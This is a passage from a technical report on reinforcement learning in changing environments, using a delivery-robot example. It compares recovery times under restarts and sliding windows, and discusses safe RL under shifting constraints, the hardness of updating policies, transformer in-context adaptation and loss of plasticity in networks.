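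The sample bound for SW-UCRL, the sliding-window algorithm of Gajane and colleagues, grows as 1/λ³ instead of 1/λ². It covers the whole run, including the steps lost after each change, so dividing it by the number of changes gives the segment length the algorithm needs. For the robot, the table compares this length with the recovery time after a restart, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Acceptable loss per step, λ | Recovery after a restart, D²S²A/λ² | Segment length for SW-UCRL, D²S²A/λ³ |
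|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| 0.05 | 320,000 | 6,400,000 |
| 0.01 | 8,000,000 | 800,000,000 |

SW-UCRL needs a window W of order D²S²A/λ² to keep its loss near λ while nothing changes. The proof treats up to 2W steps after each change as a complete loss. The segment must last about 2W/λ steps for these to add no more than about λ to the average loss, which gives the sample bound its factor of 1/λ³. The extra factor of 1/λ therefore does not mean that SW-UCRL takes that much longer to recover. A designer who can tolerate a complete failure of known length may care more about 2W than about the sample bound.

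### Harm that cannot be undone

All these recovery times require a finite diameter, but the bounds are already weak when the diameter is finite and large. Suppose a robot that drives onto the closed bridge gets stuck, and a rescue team arrives with probability 1/10,000 per step. The diameter is then about 10,000. With λ = 0.1, the factor D²S²A/λ² rises from 80,000 to 5 × 10¹¹. If no rescue ever comes, the diameter is infinite and there is no bound.

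The theorems also assume rewards between 0 and 1, and Jaksch and colleagues note that for other ranges the regret bounds grow in proportion to the width of the range. If delivering a parcel gives a reward of 1 and a collision gives −1,000, every bound becomes about a thousand times as large, and the recovery time for the same λ becomes about a million times as long. A large enough penalty for an accident may therefore make the bound uninformative, even if the agent can recover from the accident.

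Forgetting makes the problem worse, because an agent that deletes its data also deletes its evidence about which actions are dangerous. If one action causes an accident, an optimistic agent that restarts 464 times in a million steps may repeat the accident in most of those blocks. A designer could store a list of forbidden actions separately, but the list might also be wrong after a change.

### Changes the agent causes itself

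The assumption that changes do not depend on the agent's actions excludes both opponents that respond to the agent and side effects of the agent's own actions. For example, a delivery robot may wear out a bridge, or a trading program may move the prices it learned from.

In principle, the designer can include side effects in the state. Suppose the bridge closes for repairs after every 1,000 crossings. If the state includes the number of crossings since the last repair, the rules no longer change and the ordinary theory applies. But the robot's five states become 5,000, which makes the S² factor in the recovery time a million times as large. The diameter also grows, because reaching a given number of crossings can take thousands of steps.

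If the designer leaves side effects out, dynamic regret may not reflect the damage an agent does. Suppose the robot can break the bridge by carrying too heavy a load. A robot that does so on its first crossing and then always takes the road earns about 250,000 in a million steps, while a careful robot could have earned 333,333. Yet the first robot's dynamic regret is almost zero, because the best average reward falls to 1/4 as soon as the bridge breaks. Dynamic regret compares the agent with the best it could do in the current environment, including any damage it has caused, so low regret is not evidence that the agent did no damage.

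### Probing when mistakes are dangerous

The robot's lowest-regret schedule for probing the closed bridge, one try every 866 steps, includes about 577 failed crossings. If each failed crossing had a 1% chance of destroying the robot, it would have a 0.3% chance of surviving them all.

To keep the total risk below 5%, the robot could have only about five failed crossings, or one in each segment with the bridge closed. It might then take up to 100,000 steps to notice that the bridge had reopened, and its regret could rise to about 33,000. Most people would accept this regret to keep the robot, but an agent that minimizes regret would do so only if the designer had built a penalty for losing the robot into the reward.

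Research on safe reinforcement learning usually keeps harm separate from reward. In a constrained MDP, each action has a reward and a cost, and the agent maximizes its reward while keeping the expected total cost within a budget. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts these constraints with hard ones, which must hold at every step, and points out that most methods assume constraints stay valid after deployment.

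In a fixed world, safe learning algorithms usually start from a policy known to be safe. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes algorithms that explore with sublinear regret and never violate the budget, if the designer supplies a safe baseline policy. For one of them, DOPE, the regret bound is inversely proportional to the gap between the budget and the amount the baseline uses. If the budget is 0.1 accidents per episode and the baseline causes 0.05, the gap is 0.05. If a change raises the baseline's accidents to 0.09, the gap shrinks to 0.01 and the bound becomes five times as large. If the change raises them above 0.1, the baseline is no longer safe, and the agent may find this out only by having accidents.

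Some guarantees cover changing constraints. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) proves that an online learner can avoid every violation and still have sublinear dynamic regret, but only if the constraints change slowly. The learner can keep a safety margin against slow changes, but an abrupt change can make its next action unsafe before it has observed anything new. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) allows constraints to change arbitrarily and limits the total violation instead of ruling it out. This limit has the same weakness as a regret bound, because all the violations may come just after a change. The paper also cites earlier work on constrained MDPs whose rewards, costs and transitions have a limited total variation.

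Experiments suggest that agents often become less reliable after a change. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots that lost or regained a leg every million steps and had to stay below a speed limit. A robot arm also had to carry out a series of tasks without tipping over a coffee mug. The speed limit never changed, and the experimenters assumed that the agents knew when each change happened, but rewards still dropped and safety violations rose when a new task began.

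No method did well on all three of safety, reward and memory of earlier tasks. On the robot arm, a safe learning method called CPO completed 85% of tasks, but its violations spiked when the task changed and again when an earlier task returned. Safe EWC penalizes violations and protects the network weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Its violations totaled about a third of CPO's, but it completed only 14% of tasks. Violations varied so widely across runs and tasks that the exact ratio means little.

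Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, also places the main risk in the period when the agent is still detecting a change and adapting to it. His method, LILAC+, divides the predicted speed of change in conditions by the speed at which the agent has recently adapted. If the ratio exceeds 1, the agent acts more cautiously. This check is a practical counterpart to comparing recovery time with segment length.

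In a simulated motorway-merging task, LILAC+ had fewer safety violations than agents with fixed constraints or no constraints, and its reward remained competitive. But it read conditions such as traffic density directly from the simulator and relied on forecasts of how they would change. The test therefore provides little evidence about how LILAC+ would perform when changes come without notice.

### The time needed to recompute a policy

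An agent that knows exactly what has changed must still compute how to respond. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) studied how much computation this takes in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*. They start from an episodic MDP that the agent has already solved. For one action in one state, an update moves some probability from one possible next state to another. The agent must then keep its estimate of the best total reward approximately correct.

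They prove that, in the worst case, this takes almost SAH operations per update, averaged over a long series of updates. With a million states, ten actions and 100 steps per episode, SAH is a billion. A substantially faster algorithm cannot even distinguish a case where the best total reward reaches H/4 at some point from one where it always stays below H/100. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that, roughly, no algorithm can solve general logical puzzles much faster than by trying every combination.

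The proof encodes a slow search problem in the MDP. Given two collections of n sets each, the task is to tell whether a set in one collection contains a set in the other (a match) or all such pairs barely overlap. Under the hypothesis, this takes about n² operations. Papadimitriou and Peng build the first collection into the MDP's transitions and write the sets of the second into it one at a time. Each set needs only a few small updates, after which the best total reward shows whether there is a match. About n updates therefore solve a problem that takes about n² operations, so each update must take about n operations on average.

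Adding a new action is much easier to handle, and the update time depends only on the episode length and the required accuracy. The new action can raise the best total reward but never lower it, so the agent has to revise each estimate only a limited number of times. Regret theory usually excludes this kind of change because it assumes a fixed set of actions.

Papadimitriou and Peng conclude that restarting may be better than updating an old solution. This matters little for the algorithms in this report, since UCRL2 already computes each new policy from scratch. It matters more for large problems, where a designer might hope to handle a small change with a small correction. The proof covers the worst case, so such corrections may still work in many practical problems.

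### Agents that adapt through their context

The algorithms discussed so far keep a table of counts for every state and action, and use the counts to build confidence intervals. Agents based on neural networks can handle far more states, but they have neither these counts nor the intervals. A network can adapt without changing its weights by using its recent history as an input, which researchers call in-context reinforcement learning. The agent's policy can still change because its actions depend on what it has recently observed.

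Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can after enough training reach the regret rate that Wei and Luo claim for MASTER, up to logarithmic factors. The proof constructs a transformer that imitates MASTER and takes the rate from Wei and Luo's analysis. That rate is disputed, so the theorem is open to the same objections.

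It also requires at least order T³·log T training runs, which is about 7 billion for T = 1,000, before any constant factor. The construction in the proof uses layers whose width is of order T⁴·log T, or about 10¹³ for the same T. Chen and colleagues suggest that modern language models readily meet the conditions on data and size, but these figures make that doubtful, at least for this construction.

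The theorem is also of little use for MDPs with several states. Its measure of change covers only rewards, and its benchmark at every step is the highest reward available in any state. For the delivery robot, this benchmark would be 1 per step, although the best policy earns only 1/3. The theorem's assumptions exclude such a case, so it is mainly a result about bandits.

The experiments also used bandits, and the transformer trained on rewards that rose and fell in waves, the fastest of which repeated every 50 rounds. On a new wave that repeated about every 56 rounds, it matched or beat the standard algorithms, including versions that used MASTER. When the wave repeated every 40 rounds, faster than any in training, the transformer lost its advantage. Its ability to adapt seems to depend on which changes were in its training data, and the regret rate does not reflect that dependence.

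Run and Ding similarly argue in their survey that a network can learn to treat all its context as reliable if every training example describes a single unchanging task. They recommend training on histories in which earlier evidence stops being valid and the network has to change its behaviour to do well. For agents based on language models, they warn that written summaries of past experience can still sound fluent and authoritative after they become wrong.

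The bounds also give a reason to test whether an agent can reuse old evidence when earlier conditions return. The regret bounds for restarts and windows are no lower when conditions repeat, because they depend on the number of segments, not the number of different MDPs. The robot's ten segments alternate between two MDPs, and an agent that remembered both would not have to learn ten times. The lower bound for ten segments does not rule this out, since its proof uses a new, unpredictable MDP after every change.

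### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network can also adapt to a change by continuing to train, but its ability to learn may decline, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that standard deep networks lose all plasticity within a few million training updates when they learn one task after another. Some units stop responding to any input, weights grow too large, and the network's internal features become less varied, but these problems do not always occur together.

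Restarting UCRL2 returns it to exactly its initial state, so it learns as quickly in the tenth segment as in the first. The recovery time D²S²A/λ² relies on this. If each recovery took 10% longer than the one before, the tenth would take about 2.4 times as long as the first. The regret bounds for tabular algorithms do not cover a learner that slows down like this.

Resets also help networks, but they differ from UCRL2's restarts. A common method resets the last layers of the network and keeps the stored experience, while UCRL2 deletes the experience. If the environment has changed, a network that is reset and then trained on old data will relearn the old environment. Discarding old data helps after a change, both in theory and in the experiments that Iten and colleagues ran with simulated robots and a real car. A network may also need its weights renewed, but the regret bounds don't show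 when or by how much.

Resets do not solve every problem either. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added controlled amounts of noise to three simulated control tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, and the benefit grew with the noise in the observations. In the most difficult settings, however, the main cause of failure was instability in temporal-difference learning, in which a network trains on targets computed partly from its own predictions. Plasticity loss was also most pronounced early in training, so it can affect agents that have not been running for long.

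An agent's reliability also depends on how suddenly the environment changes. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that networks can keep their plasticity when tasks change gradually. Even when tasks change abruptly, blending the old task into the new one during training reduces the loss of plasticity. A change of a given size adds the same amount to the variation budget V whether it is sudden or gradual, but a neural network can recover less easily from a sudden one. Blending is possible only if the designer knows that a change is coming or can still generate data from the old task.
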